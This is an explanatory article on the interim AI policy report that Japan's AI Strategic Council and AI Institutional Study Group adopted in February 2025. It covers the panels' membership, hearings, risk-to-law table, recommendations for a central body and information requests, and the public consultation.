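# The interim report of Japan's AI Institutional Study Group, December 2024 to February 2025

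## Who wrote the report, and why did Japan want one in 2024?

The interim report is a twenty-page policy paper on artificial intelligence (AI) by two expert panels of the Japanese government, the AI Strategic Council and the AI Institutional Study Group. The panels approved a draft on 26 December 2024 and, after a public consultation, adopted the final text, *中間とりまとめ* (2025) ("interim summary"), on 4 February 2025. They advised the government to give AI policy a stronger central body and a legal basis for asking companies for information, and otherwise to rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary guidelines.

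Japan had no AI-specific law at the time. The European Union had just brought one into force, and surveys suggested that Japanese people distrusted the existing rules and used AI less than people in other large economies.

### The panels and their members

The Study Group sat under the AI Strategic Council, which sat under the cabinet's Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council. The chief cabinet secretary chairs the Promotion Council, and every minister belongs to it. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the AI Strategic Council on 9 May 2023, as ChatGPT spread rapidly. He told a group of young AI entrepreneurs that much would depend on whether the government could match the speed of the field, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt to Set Up Strategic Conference on AI* (2023). On 19 July 2024, the AI Strategic Council's members agreed to create the Study Group, circulating papers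 instead of meeting, as the minutes of the Council's tenth session (2024) show.

Under its founding document (2024), the Study Group met in private, its chair published minutes, and the Cabinet Office supplied the secretariat. Cabinet Office officials probably contributed much of the text. When the panels approved the draft, the chair thanked the secretariat for putting it together, according to the minutes of the joint meeting of 26 December 2024.

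Yutaka Matsuo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, chaired both panels. The AI Strategic Council had eight members: four academics, a lawyer and three company heads. The Study Group had fourteen. Five of them, including Matsuo, held university posts, and two practised at large law firms. Five more came from industry: employees of Fujitsu and the telecommunications group NTT, officers of a deep-learning association and a software association, and an NEC employee who also held a post at Keidanren, the main business federation. Yuka Kakinuma, of a national association of consumer advisers, was the only member from a consumer body.

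The deputy chair, Akiko Murakami, headed Japan's AI Safety Institute. Ten ministries and five government-affiliated organisations founded the institute in February 2024 to study how to evaluate AI safety, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025).

### Japanese law before the report

Japan dealt with AI through general statutes, sector rules and voluntary guidance. In the final text, the panels matched fourteen kinds of risk to existing laws. For instance, the Penal Code and the Civil Code applied to deepfakes, and vehicle and product liability law applied to malfunctioning self-driving cars. Criminal cases had already arisen over pornographic videos altered to show celebrities' faces, a computer virus written with generative AI, and a fraud that used a woman invented with generative AI. The panels entered "none" only for the fear that people might lose control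 of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities across many tasks).

Some of the existing laws are only loosely related to the AI risks they were matched with. For example, the panels listed the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention for suicides by people absorbed in conversation with an AI, but the act sets out public policy on prevention and contains no rules for chatbots.

The main guidance was the AI Guidelines for Business, which the communications and industry ministries published in April 2024 by merging and updating older guidelines. The guidelines are for companies that develop AI, provide it in systems or services, or use it. Their ten common principles include safety, fairness, privacy, transparency, accountability and innovation. The ministries set goals, let companies decide how to meet them, and planned to keep revising the document. They released version 1.01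 in November 2024 and, according to Ichikawa's (2025) timeline of Japanese AI policy, version 1.1 in March 2025.

The guidelines carry no penalties. According to the minutes of the joint meeting of 2 August 2024, one member of the Study Group had explained the guidelines to foreign companies, which turned their attention to other subjects when they learned there were no penalties. The member thought the major companies did comply, but also wanted Japan to be able to compel disclosure. This mattered because much of the AI used in Japan came from abroad.

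### The May 2024 paper on AI legislation

The government had begun to look beyond guidelines before the Study Group existed. From November 2023, officials surveyed how companies used AI and what other countries were doing, because critics doubted that self-regulation would reduce risk enough and some argued that fair competition required rules. In its *AI White Paper 2024*, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party called for combining soft law (guidelines and standards without legal force) with the minimum necessary hard law.

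The survey led to the AI Strategy Team's *General Understanding on AI Legal System* (2024). The team, a group of officials under a deputy chief cabinet secretary, sorted companies by role and level of risk. It considered guidelines sufficient for low-risk AI, and left high-risk uses such as medical devices and self-driving cars mainly to the laws of each sector. For developers of high-impact, high-risk AI, such as large foundation models, it suggested considering whether a statute should supplement the guidelines, because downstream companies and people have difficulty controlling a model's risks once it has spread widely.

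The team also sketched how such a law might work through "co-regulation". A statute would set basic duties on managing risk and providing information, and government and industry would write the detailed rules together at a specialist body such as the AI Safety Institute. For AI that criminals were likely to misuse, the team reported calls for ordering improvements to a product and publishing the names of those responsible.

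All of this was tentative. The team weighed the public confidence that rules might bring against compliance costs and the possibility that they would discourage business. It noted that rules would be hard to enforce online against developers who ignored them, and doubted that a model's size would remain a good measure of its risk. Members of the AI Strategic Council supported the paper on 22 May 2024. One of them expected criticism because it was unclear what "high risk" meant and which rules would suit it, according to the minutes of the Council's ninth session (2024).

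People still expected a law on AI developers when the Study Group began meeting. Jiji Press (2024) reported its first meeting under the headline *Japan Govt Kicks Off Talks on Regulations for AI Developers*.

### Foreign models

The panels open the final text by setting out three approaches. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI into four risk levels. It bans AI that threatens people's safety or fundamental rights and requires assessments before high-risk systems reach the market. Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation and disclose information about training data. If a model poses systemic risk, for example because its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, its provider must also evaluate it and report incidents.

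In the United States, large developers made voluntary commitments from July 2023. An executive order of October 2023 then used the Defense Production Act, a national security statute, to make companies tell the government if they were developing potentially dual-use models (ones with both civilian and military applications) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Interim Report (Tentative)*, the provisional English translation of the draft, presents this order as current policy. The new administration revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the panels had to add the revocation to the final text, which they adopted fifteen days later.

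The change weakened an argument from May 2024, when the AI Strategy Team pointed out that the EU and the United States, despite their differences, both placed legal duties on the developers of the largest models. By February 2025 the United States no longer did so at federal level, though California had passed two transparency laws, one on AI-generated content and one on training data.

The panels wanted to build on the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had launched in May 2023 as chair of the G7. It produced voluntary guiding principles for everyone involved with AI and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems. The G7 leaders endorsed both in December 2023. Japan then gathered a "Friends Group" of supporting countries and regions, which had 49 members at its launch in May 2024 and 55 by December. Domestic rules in line with these texts would suit companies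 that operate across borders, and the panels hoped other countries would copy those rules.

At the December meeting, one Study Group member said that Japanese employers who used AI in hiring did not appear to follow an OECD principle that Japan had helped to write. Under that principle, people harmed by an AI decision can challenge it.

### Survey evidence

The panels used opinion surveys to argue that the existing rules did not reassure people. Their main figures came from a study of trust in AI by the accounting firm KPMG, which surveyed 17,193 people, about 1,000 in each of 17 countries. In Japan, 13% thought current rules and laws made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country in the study, and 77% thought AI needed regulation. Japan ranked in the middle on the need for regulation, so it stood out for its low confidence in existing law. The answers don't show what kind of regulation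 people wanted.

When a survey asked 4,000 people in Japan what they wanted from government, 66% chose stronger legal measures against the misuse of AI and crimes committed with it. The survey was part of *Innovation Nippon 2024*, a research project that a member of the AI Strategic Council ran with Google's Japanese arm.

Low use of AI was the panels' other concern. They took these figures from the communications ministry's 2024 white paper and gave no sample sizes:

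| Country | Individuals using generative AI | Companies using it in their work |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9.1% | 46.8% |
| United States | 46.3% | 84.7% |
| China | 56.3% | 84.4% |
| Germany | 34.6% | 72.7% |
| United Kingdom | 39.8% | not given |

The KPMG figures date from 2023 and the white paper from 2024, a long time ago for a technology that spreads this fast.

The panels argued from the two sets of numbers that people hesitate to use AI because they worry about it, so rules that make it trustworthy will also promote its use. Their evidence for this link was weak. In a 2023 survey, the research company Cross Marketing asked 620 people who had no clear wish to use generative AI what would change their minds. Only about 22% chose each of the leading answers, which were a way to monitor and audit its use, a way to tell fact from falsehood, and rules on privacy.

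### Meetings and hearings

The Study Group met seven times, three of them jointly with the AI Strategic Council.

| Date | Meeting | Business |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2024 | 1st, joint | Current AI policy and members' opening views |
| 23 August 2024 | 2nd | Hearings: law professor George Shishido, the education company Benesse, the city of Kobe, the research network AI Japan, lawyer Takayuki Matsuo |
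| 10 September 2024 | 3rd | Hearings: the AI companies ABEJA and Preferred Networks, Yamato Transport, the Japanese committee for international AI standards |
| 12 September 2024 | 4th | Hearings: Google, Microsoft, Meta, Professor Osamu Sudo, NTT, Sumitomo Mitsui |
| 26 December 2024 | 5th | Draft report |
| 26 December 2024 | 6th, joint | Approval of the draft |
| 4 February 2025 | 7th, joint | Final text |

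Kishida opened the work by setting out four principles, which were to balance risk against innovation, keep the rules flexible, keep them compatible with international ones, and ensure the government bought and used AI properly. The members disagreed from the start about new law. One wanted a modest legal foundation early, before it was too late to respond to new dangers. Another warned that rules stricter than America's would remove the advantage of developing AI in Japan. A third opposed hard regulation for the moment but wanted model developers to report regularly on their risk management, and to report serious incidents when they happened.

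Nine of the fifteen witnesses were companies. The others were two professors, a lawyer, a city, a research network and a standards committee. According to the minutes of 10 September 2024, one member had the impression that businesses broadly preferred soft law, with existing statutes applied to each use of AI. Preferred Networks wanted legislation only where market pressure failed to drive out bad products. ABEJA's lawyer, Naohiro Furukawa, argued that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system without considering its use, and that many disclosure duties produce information of no value.

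The large American companies disagreed with one another at the meeting of 12 September 2024, according to the minutes. Google wanted the government to improve existing law and fill only the gaps. Meta argued that a developer should not be held responsible for harm done by a company that misuses its model. Microsoft went much further than either, proposing that developers of very high-risk models be required to notify the government and that operators of the computing infrastructure need a licence. NTT, which also had an employee on the Study Group, wanted the government to start with guidelines and legislate once actual cases of harm showed where law was needed.

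None of the fifteen witnesses represented authors, artists or other rights holders, and people later raised this in the public consultation. At the AI Strategic Council's meeting in May 2024, members had described creators as anxious and copyright holders as wary of AI. The panels noted in the final text that other parts of government had examined copyright separately. No consumer or civic groups were on the witness list either, although one member had asked on 10 September how matters looked to ordinary people.

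In August, Matsuo had spoken of an interim report in the autumn. The Study Group did not meet between 12 September and 26 December, and by the December meeting Shigeru Ishiba had succeeded Kishida. The group discussed the draft on the morning of 26 December and approved it with the Council in a half-hour session at the prime minister's office, where Ishiba told his ministers to prepare a bill. The last meeting, on 4 February 2025, also lasted half an hour, according to its minutes (2025).

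## What did the report recommend, and how was it meant to work?

The panels advised the government to regulate AI companies by statute only where it could not expect the companies to deal with a risk voluntarily. Most of the recommendations therefore concern the government itself: who coordinates AI policy, what guidance the government writes, and what information it may ask companies for.

### Why the panels avoided penalties

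In the final text, the panels compared three instruments. A statute with penalties is effective because public authorities can compel compliance. But rules that affect people's rights have to be clear, so officials need time to define their scope, and the panels feared that such rules would hold back the field. Guidelines can keep up with the technology and with other countries, but they depend on companies' willingness to follow them. The third instrument was a statute that sets out duties without penalties, which the panels argued would still exert some discipline on Japanese and foreign companies because the duties would be law.

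They added, without citing evidence, that Japanese companies are generally thought to take compliance seriously and so might respond to new rules by holding back research and services more than necessary. Preferred Networks had made a related argument at the 10 September hearing, saying that Japan could not start with strict rules and relax them later, because a country that fell behind in AI would never catch up.

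The panels also wanted ministries to apply existing laws before anyone wrote new ones, since the need for protection varies with how AI is used. Any new regulation should protect only the rights and interests that need it, draw a clear line between what it restricts and permits, avoid favouring a particular technology, and be manageable for start-ups. The panels left open whether such rules should apply to researchers who build a harmful AI to study safety.

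The interim report left room for stricter law. If an AI system caused serious harm to life, property, public safety or national security, or was very likely to, the government should consider regulating it according to how serious the risk was. Officials would first have to work out which property of which kind of model caused the harm, and to whom, so the panels gave great weight to surveys of how companies develop and use AI. In September, one member had questioned how the government would establish the facts and what it would do with them.

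### The table of risks and laws

The preference for existing law rested on the panels' table of fourteen risks, half of which appear here in shortened form:

| Risk | Example | Laws the panels listed |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Unsuitable AI decisions on hiring, dismissal or staff appraisal | Labour laws, the Civil Code, the personal information law, and laws against hate speech and discrimination |
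| Disinformation | False claims about an election candidate | Penal Code, Civil Code, election law, online platform law |
| Wrong official decisions | A person loses a public service through an AI error | Constitution (due process), Administrative Procedure Act |
| Cyberattacks | Someone writes a virus with generative AI | Penal Code, law against unauthorised computer access |
| False output | Generative AI misleads its user | Civil Code |
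| Environmental load | AI development raises electricity demand and emissions | Law on global warming countermeasures |
| Loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI) | People cannot control the system and society falls into disorder | None |

The panels did not assess whether these laws are sufficient or how often authorities enforce them. The rows also differ a great deal. Government bodies had published guidance in early 2024 on how copyright and trade secret law applies to AI. For false output, the panels listed only the general rules on contracts and civil wrongs, under which the person harmed normally has to sue.

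The interim report made no specific recommendation on the row marked "none", and noted elsewhere only that some people expect AGI to appear. Witnesses had discussed AGI at the hearing of 12 September. Google's representative said there was no consensus on what would count as AGI and wanted research into models' capabilities first. Professor Osamu Sudo thought generative AI alone was probably not enough to produce AGI, but said Japan had to consider the question because the EU and international bodies were already doing so. When the Study Group discussed the draft on the morning of 26 December 2024, one member mentioned lawsuits abroad over whether chatbots had led people to suicide or violence, according to the minutes.

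### The recommendations

The panels advised statutes mainly for what the government would do, and left companies' own conduct largely to voluntary effort.

| Recommendation | Who would act | Did the panels advise a statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Command function | A central government body | Yes, including power to ask ministries for cooperation |
| Basic plan | The central body | Yes |
| Government guideline | The government writes it and companies follow it voluntarily | Yes, for the government's task |
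| Information along the supply chain | Developers and providers | No separate disclosure duty |
| Surveys of AI practice | The government, with companies' cooperation | Yes |
| Investigation of serious incidents | The government, with companies' cooperation | Yes |
| Equal coverage of foreign companies | The government | The rules should cover them explicitly |
| Safety evaluation and certification | Companies and outside certifiers | No |
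| Procurement and use | Ministries and local governments | No |

The "command function" (司令塔機能) is a central body that steers AI policy across all ministries. The provisional English translation of the draft calls it a "strategic leadership board". The panels argued that AI can pass from research into use so quickly that the stages overlap, so separate ministries cannot handle them one after another. They also said many ministries had to take part because AI has military uses and criminals can misuse it. A statute would make clear that the central body could ask ministries for cooperation, but the panels did not propose letting it give them orders. Members of the Study Group still hoped for a forceful body. One warned that ministries left to themselves sometimes act late, and wanted the body to push them.

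The central body would also draw up the basic plan, a government-wide strategy for safe research, development and use of AI. The panels wanted the plan to include the measures that ministries had to carry out together, but they set no targets or deadlines for it.

The government guideline would turn the Hiroshima AI Process and similar international norms into advice for companies. The panels suggested using it to ask developers to reduce inappropriate output, share information about a system's main features and risks, and support suitable transparency about training data. They added these examples after the public consultation. In December, a member had asked how the guideline would relate to the AI Guidelines for Business and wanted something simple enough for companies to act on. The communications ministry intended to keep updating the business guidelines after any new law took effect,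 according to the minutes of the 4 February meeting.

To make AI more transparent, the panels said developers should inform providers and providers should inform users. A developer trains a model and hands it to a provider, which may train it further before offering a service. The system's abilities and risks may have changed by the time it reaches users, who cannot see how the developer dealt with the original risks. The panels limited disclosure to truly necessary information, because sharing more could burden companies and expose trade secrets.

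ABEJA's lawyer told the Study Group that companies' results from red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) could not be compared until the companies agreed on methods and test data. On labels for AI-generated content, the panels said only that Japan should watch the countries that had made labels compulsory. They also supported technical measures such as digital watermarks and records of a file's origin.

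#### Surveys, investigations and foreign companies

The government would survey how companies develop, provide and use AI, and publish what people need to know while respecting trade secrets. The panels wanted officials to collect information on the safety, transparency and supply chains of models that many people use every day in particular, so that users could choose safer products. They also wanted officials to find out how far operators of essential services had adopted AI.

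The government would investigate when AI used in Japan seriously harmed people's rights or interests, or when officials detected that such harm was very likely. It would establish the cause, give guidance or advice to those involved where necessary, and inform the public. The panels did not define a serious incident and expected officials to judge from the cases and knowledge they accumulated. In August, one member had wanted companies to report incidents unprompted, but the panels did not propose this. A member described incident reporting as the subject industry was watching most closely.

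Surveys and investigations both need information from companies, so the panels wanted a legal basis for requesting it from Japanese and foreign businesses alike. Exempting foreign companies would put domestic ones at a disadvantage. Officials could send requests to a foreign company's Japanese branch or representative, if it had one. Preferred Networks had said that foreign companies could not realistically be expected to give Japan information related to national security, even if a law required it.

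#### Certification and government use

The panels expected developers, providers and users to assess their own systems, with help from outside experts and testing tools. If a useful form of third-party certification emerged, companies could use it to show customers that a system was safe or that an organisation managed AI well. The panels suggested incentives for certified companies, different levels of certification for different uses, and a way to accredit certifiers. International standards would take priority. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission had published a standard for managing AI in December 2023, and a witness from the Japanese standards committee expected international certification to begin soon. NTT's witness doubted that anyone could set reasonable criteria for certifying AI, because the right criteria depend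 on the use.

Government procurement was a way to influence companies without regulating them. Public procurement accounts for roughly 10 to 15% of GDP in OECD countries, according to slides by Fumiko Kudo, a member of the Study Group. Japan had rules on supply-chain risk in government IT purchases but none specific to AI, so the panels recommended guidelines for government purchases of AI. They hoped private companies would consult the guidelines too.

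The panels also wanted ministries and local governments to use more AI themselves, but cautiously where people's rights were at stake. They cited an automated system used in Michigan to detect unemployment benefit fraud. Over two years from 2013, it had an error rate of 93% and wrongly accused 20,000 people.

### What stayed with existing ministries

The panels left medical devices, self-driving cars and essential services such as infrastructure to the ministries that already regulated them. Those ministries were to apply their current laws and guidelines and keep talking to industry. If these could not handle a new risk, the government should first clarify how they applied, then consider revising them or creating new ones. The panels gave the example of many connected AI systems behaving unexpectedly and disrupting society as a whole. They left it to the security ministries to address the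 use of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and proposed no particular measures.

The study group also doubted the computing-power thresholds that the EU and the United States had used to identify the riskiest models. It said that developers were producing capable models that did not depend on scale, so the government needed to study which factors mattered. Microsoft had defended such thresholds in September, arguing that they would match American and European rules and that operators of computing infrastructure can measure a customer's computation without inspecting the model. But it conceded that small language models might make computation a poorer measure in future. Preferred Networks opposed rules based on size because the quality of training data was becoming more important.

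The panels raised this doubt in the draft, weeks before the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with a small, cheap and capable model. They did not suggest a better measure.

### An example: AI that screens job applicants

The panels said the government should find out what was happening in practice because they were concerned about unsuitable AI that screens job applicants and AI that confuses consumers. At the joint meeting of 26 December, a member said that AI screening had spread from American companies to Japan, although critics thought its results were unscientific and possibly discriminatory. Researchers strongly opposed the use of software said to read emotions from applicants' faces.

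Suppose that a Japanese employer buys such software from a provider that built it on a foreign developer's model, and that the software unfairly marks down some applicants. The scheme would apply as follows:

1. The government guideline would encourage the developer to reduce unsuitable output and to tell the provider about the model's risks. The provider would tell the employer. Nobody would have to tell the applicants, because the "user" in this chain is the employer.
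2. In a survey, the government could ask all three companies how they tested and used the software.
3. If the employer had broken a labour, privacy or discrimination law, the responsible ministry could enforce that law with whatever powers it provides.
4. If the harm was serious, the government could also investigate the cause, advise the companies and inform the public.

A company could decline to cooperate at the first, second or fourth step. The panels proposed no fine or order to make it comply, so the process would end there unless officials could show from other evidence that it had broken an existing law. This is a particular problem in hiring, because rejected applicants rarely know how software scored them and the company holds most of the evidence.

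Publicity was the main remaining source of pressure. The panels wanted the government to publish what it learned, but did not say whether it could name companies. On 20 January 2025, while the consultation was still open, Jiji Press reported that officials planned a bill that would let the government name companies in malicious cases that existing laws could not handle. The bill would give companies a duty to cooperate, but would contain no penalties or improvement orders.

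### Disagreements over the design

At the December meeting, Matsuo said he was impressed by a member's remark that the proposals went beyond a simple choice between hard and soft law. He added that Japan might have the most advanced system in the world. In his view, soft law would cover what it could, while a stronger central body and some power to investigate would let the government respond quickly. George Shishido, the law professor who gave evidence in August, had also recommended combining hard and soft law in his slides. He warned that a general AI law would regulate too much or too little while Japan had so little experience of using AI and finding its problems.

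Outside observers disagreed about how strict the proposals were. In *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, Hiroki Habuka, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described them as a light touch. He saw a marked departure from early 2024, when the ruling party and the government's May paper had considered new rules for large foundation models. He attributed the change to the difficulty of assessing advanced models, the Trump administration's deregulation, and the ruling party's loss of its majority in October 2024, which made ambitious laws harder to pass. *Japan takes steps to regulate AI amid growing public concerns, global trends* (2025), a summary by the regulatory news service MLex, said the panels called for "mandatory cooperation". Habuka's description fits the scheme better, because the panels proposed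 no way to compel a company that refused to cooperate.

Habuka thought the approach reasonable because he believed AI mostly amplifies existing risks. But he worried that it was unfair to companies that cooperated, since they might be criticised for what they disclosed while those that refused escaped scrutiny. He wanted the government to use its requests to collect examples of good practice, and to limit who saw sensitive answers. He also criticised the Study Group's closed discussions and wanted a more open process in future.

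*Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, which the National Bureau of Asian Research published after the AI Promotion Act had passed, argues that rules without penalties work in Japan because government and industry cooperate and companies respond to social pressure. This is more plausible for Japanese companies than for the foreign ones that had lost interest in the AI Guidelines for Business.

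One member argued on 26 December for starting without penalties, because they would make everyone concentrate on the fine detail of each duty. The member said Japan could consider a further step once it had experience of the system. The panels said in *Overviews of Interim Report*, their one-page English summary, that the government should keep reviewing the legal system after carrying out the recommendations. A member who spoke for business praised the draft for its consideration of companies and wanted the government, before debating binding law, to identify the risks that existing rules missed in each industry.

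Other members wanted firmer protection. At the same meeting, one called for strict legal rules on consumer fraud, citing deepfake investment scams, fake shopping sites and AI-driven phishing attacks. The panels listed the Penal Code's fraud provisions in their table but did not recommend new ones. In February, a member said that the state's duty to protect people's lives, property and rights could sometimes outweigh short-term innovation.

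Another member worried about oversight of the central body, which would need expert staff, a budget and the power to gather information quickly. This member wanted it to publish its reasoning as far as possible and to have an independent institution audit decisions that involved trade secrets or national security. The panels had already written that officials must respect due process and not use their powers arbitrarily when asking companies to cooperate. The panels adopted the final text at that meeting without providing for an independent audit.

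## What did the public consultation say, and what did it change?

The government received 4,557 comments on the draft between 27 December 2024 and 23 January 2025. In the secretariat's summary, individuals mainly wanted binding rules, especially on copyright and deepfakes, while companies mainly wanted any new demands on them to be narrow and clear. The panels edited the draft but kept all its recommendations, and adopted the final text twelve days after the consultation closed.

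### Who commented, and on what

According to the secretariat's results document, 1,868 individuals made 4,217 of the comments, and 38 companies and other organisations made the remaining 340. One submission could count as many comments, and individuals averaged just over two each and organisations about nine. The Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟), a business group headed by Hiroshi Mikitani, made 19 entries in a single document, *「AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見書* (2024), which it misdated by a year.

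| Part of the draft | Comments from individuals | Comments from organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Existing laws and soft law | 975 (23%) | 41 (12%) |
| Introduction | 485 (12%) | 30 (9%) |
| Developers, providers and users | 456 (11%) | 23 (7%) |
| Transparency and appropriateness | 250 (6%) | 46 (14%) |
| Surveys and serious incidents | 92 (2%) | 25 (7%) |
| Safety evaluation and certification | 50 (1%) | 15 (4%) |

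Individuals focused on whether Japan needed any new law. Organisations commented most on the part of the draft about transparency, which covered the information companies would have to share.

These figures do not measure public opinion, because the respondents chose to take part and the secretariat did not say how many of the 1,868 individuals held each view. The secretariat published what it considered the main comments and edited some of them.

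In its full submission, the association objected to the passage on certification. It wrote that earlier Japan-only schemes had often raised costs and kept start-ups out, and it doubted that any body could assess AI competently and neutrally. The secretariat's summary omitted this objection and listed the association among those who considered certification important, though elsewhere it credited the association with a general remark about burdens on start-ups. The summary was incomplete but not false, because the association had also asked for an early debate on what kind of certification Japan should have.

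Rights holders had no hearing before the Study Group, but they could comment in the consultation. Six of the 38 organisations represented or belonged to the creative industries and the press, including the newspaper publishers' association, the Recording Industry Association of Japan and the animation and film association NAFCA. The secretariat also listed the music copyright society JASRAC, Universal Music and a film copyright association, but attributed no published comment to these three. Several individuals asked the government to include rights holders among the panel's members and witnesses.

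Prime Minister Ishiba had already ordered a bill the day before the consultation opened, and Cabinet Office officials were revising its wording by 20 January, according to their drafting paper of that date. The four-week comment period was still longer than those that followed. The newspaper publishers complained in November 2025 that the government had allowed less than a week for comments on its outlines of the basic plan and the guideline. The Japan Association of New Economy made the same complaint about a new draft of the plan in June 2026 and asked for about a month.

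### Penalties

Many individuals thought existing laws and guidelines were too weak and wanted rules with penalties. They cited deepfake pornography, threats against artists by users of generative AI, and automated programs that disrupt businesses by collecting data indiscriminately. One wrote that few people in Japan go to court, so creators who cannot afford a lawsuit put up with infringement. This is a weakness in the panels' reliance on general civil law.

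Another individual wanted compulsory labels on anything made even partly with AI, and suggested that Japan could relax the rules as the technology advanced. At the hearings, Preferred Networks had rejected the idea of setting rules first and relaxing them later.

The Japan Association of New Economy opposed penalties because they might discourage research, and preferred duties without them. In its full submission, it argued that a basic plan, a government guideline and surveys of companies would make AI safe enough and attract foreign investment. Fujitsu supported using existing laws and guidelines first and legislating only where they failed.

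Some individuals wanted stricter rules, but one asked for a flexible guideline that would keep up with the technology, and another wanted help for businesses abused on social media by opponents of AI.

JEITA, the electronics industry association, questioned the panels' argument that new rules might make Japanese companies overcautious, but the panels kept the passage. JEITA said that foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan, so the habits of Japanese companies were a poor basis for the argument.

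### Training data and labels

The newspaper publishers' association wanted stronger copyright protection and a legal duty on AI companies to disclose their training data. It cited the EU, where copyright holders can, under certain conditions, opt out of having their work used for training, and a US Justice Department proposal to let websites stop Google from using their information in search answers. The association called for urgent changes to the law, including copyright law, according to MLex's *Japan AI policy needs stronger copyright protection, says media group* (2025).

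The recording industry proposed a more specific system, in which AI companies would keep records of the works they used in training and those affected could obtain the information quickly through a set procedure. The industry also wanted compulsory labels on AI-generated content and a duty to disclose who had made a deepfake, so that victims could seek redress.

NAFCA wanted the panels to treat suppliers of training data as main actors alongside developers, providers and users, because generative AI cannot exist without that data. It also asked for new rights to protect ordinary people's voices, because existing publicity rights mainly help celebrities. The secretariat answered that the draft already mentioned data suppliers as people to bear in mind.

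The company AiCAN made a similar request for people who benefit or suffer from an AI system's decisions, a group that would include job applicants whom an employer screens with AI. The secretariat said the panels had already acknowledged that other people were involved, but the panels did not name this group in the draft or the final text.

Amazon urged caution about requiring companies to disclose training data or explain how their systems reach results. NTT Data took a position between the companies and the rights holders. It wanted a statute to make developers give providers certain information that providers need to account for their own services. But it thought the information that users need varies too much for a statute. SoftBank suggested standards that would let authors reserve their rights in a form that AI companies' software can read, such as the robots.txt files that websites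 use to instruct web crawlers.

### Information requests

Companies accepted that the government needed some information but wanted tight limits on what it could ask for:

- Amazon wanted each request to concern a specific risk and to cover only the minimum necessary.
- Google asked the government to follow international practice and avoid formats particular to Japan.
- The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, opposed disclosure requirements that could expose trade secrets, personal data or security weaknesses.
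- NTT Data thought requests should rest on voluntary guidelines unless serious harm had occurred or was likely.
- SoftBank asked how officials would store what they received.

The Japan Association of New Economy was more willing to accept surveys than the secretariat's summary suggests. In its full submission, it wrote that dealing with malicious businesses required surveys and rules for carrying them out.

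One individual argued that a government request carries some compulsion in practice even when a company is legally free to refuse, and that the government should therefore establish beforehand that each request has a legitimate purpose and is relevant, necessary and proportionate. If this is right, the lack of penalties protects companies less than it appears to, the limits they asked for matter more, and the panels' scheme would be more effective than it looks. The argument is more convincing for companies that depend on good relations with Japanese officials than for foreign developers with little presence in the country.

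### Serious incidents

Microsoft wanted any reporting requirement to cover only confirmed incidents, not potential ones or near misses. The draft contained no such requirement. The panels did not change the scope of government investigations, which still included likely harm.

Salesforce pointed out that if something goes wrong during development, later adjustment or use, a company at one point in the supply chain may be unable to get the information needed to find the cause. Bengo4.com (弁護士ドットコム), an online legal services company, warned that strict reporting duties under the personal information law had sometimes delayed companies' responses to their own customers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, wanted new rules to match existing ones on reporting cyberattacks.

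Meta and NTT Data asked for definitions or examples of a serious incident, but the panels still gave none. Some individuals wanted the government to study the harm AI had caused before studying how people used AI, and others asked for an office where victims could get help.

### Certification

SoftBank and NAFCA both supported certification. SoftBank wanted it to promote systems that respected Japanese language and culture, and suggested that certifiers also consider where a company kept its data. NAFCA hoped that certification would let developers prove that they respected copyright, since distrust of training data had spread to generative AI as a whole.

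Bengo4.com opposed a certification system because advanced technology is difficult to evaluate. BSA preferred that companies assess high-risk uses themselves until auditing standards matured, and Microsoft wanted to limit third-party certification to high-risk uses. Amazon noted that AI auditors had no agreed professional standards and no body to guarantee the quality of their work. Hitachi considered technical certification extremely difficult and suggested certifying how companies manage AI instead.

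The strongest objections were to certifying AI systems themselves. The panels had already presented this as a future possibility, and they did not significantly change the passage.

### Foreign companies

There was much more agreement on applying the rules to foreign companies. SoftBank warned that some might weigh possible penalties against profits and choose to operate in legal grey areas, which could drive domestic competitors out of business. Fujitsu, NAFCA, the Japan Association of New Economy and the national association of consumer advisers also wanted foreign and domestic companies treated equally. JEITA suggested following the personal information law, which already applies to businesses abroad, while keeping the rules consistent with the EU's.

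Equal treatment still left open how strict the rules should be. SoftBank and NAFCA asked for consistent rules at home and abroad, while Microsoft stressed that Japan's rules should work with other countries' so that companies could combine components from several markets. One individual doubted that Japan could apply its rules abroad and asked the government to show how they would fit international standards.

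### The government's replies

The secretariat answered most comments, whether supportive or critical, with the same statement that it had noted the opinion and expected it to inform future policy. It promised to change the text in only 18 of its roughly 120 published replies, and several of those changes were small corrections, such as using the proper name of the Hiroshima principles.

Some replies explained the panels' thinking. The financial data association FDUA asked why the draft used the word "warnings" in one place and "guidance and advice" in another. The secretariat replied that warnings would go to the general public, while guidance and advice would go to those involved in an incident.

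Individuals had asked for new penalties because they found existing law and voluntary measures inadequate. The secretariat replied that the Penal Code and other laws already dealt with misuse of AI. It promised to add examples and to describe what the voluntary guideline might contain.

### Changes between the draft and the final text

A comparison of the draft with the final text shows these main changes, apart from updates on events abroad:

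| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Government guideline | Should reflect the Hiroshima AI Process and similar norms | Adds possible advice on harmful output, sharing information about risks, and training-data transparency |
| Labels | Mentions watermarks and records of origin | Adds that some countries require labels or notices, and that Japan should watch them |
| Criminal misuse | No actual cases | Adds cases of defamation, virus-writing and fraud |
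| Bias at work | Hiring and dismissal, under "employment-related laws" | Adds staff appraisal, under "labour-related laws" |
| Suicide after absorption in conversation with an AI | No relevant law | Basic Act on Suicide Prevention |
| Limits on government requests | Rule of law, due process and accountable administration | Adds fundamental human rights, especially privacy |
| Copyright | Not mentioned among the subjects that other ministries handle separately | Adds that the responsible ministries have examined it |
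| Public education | No call for wider AI literacy | Calls retraining and AI literacy important |
| Closing sentence | Japan should be the easiest place to research and deploy AI | Japan should be the easiest place to develop and use AI, with a system based on "human-centred values" |

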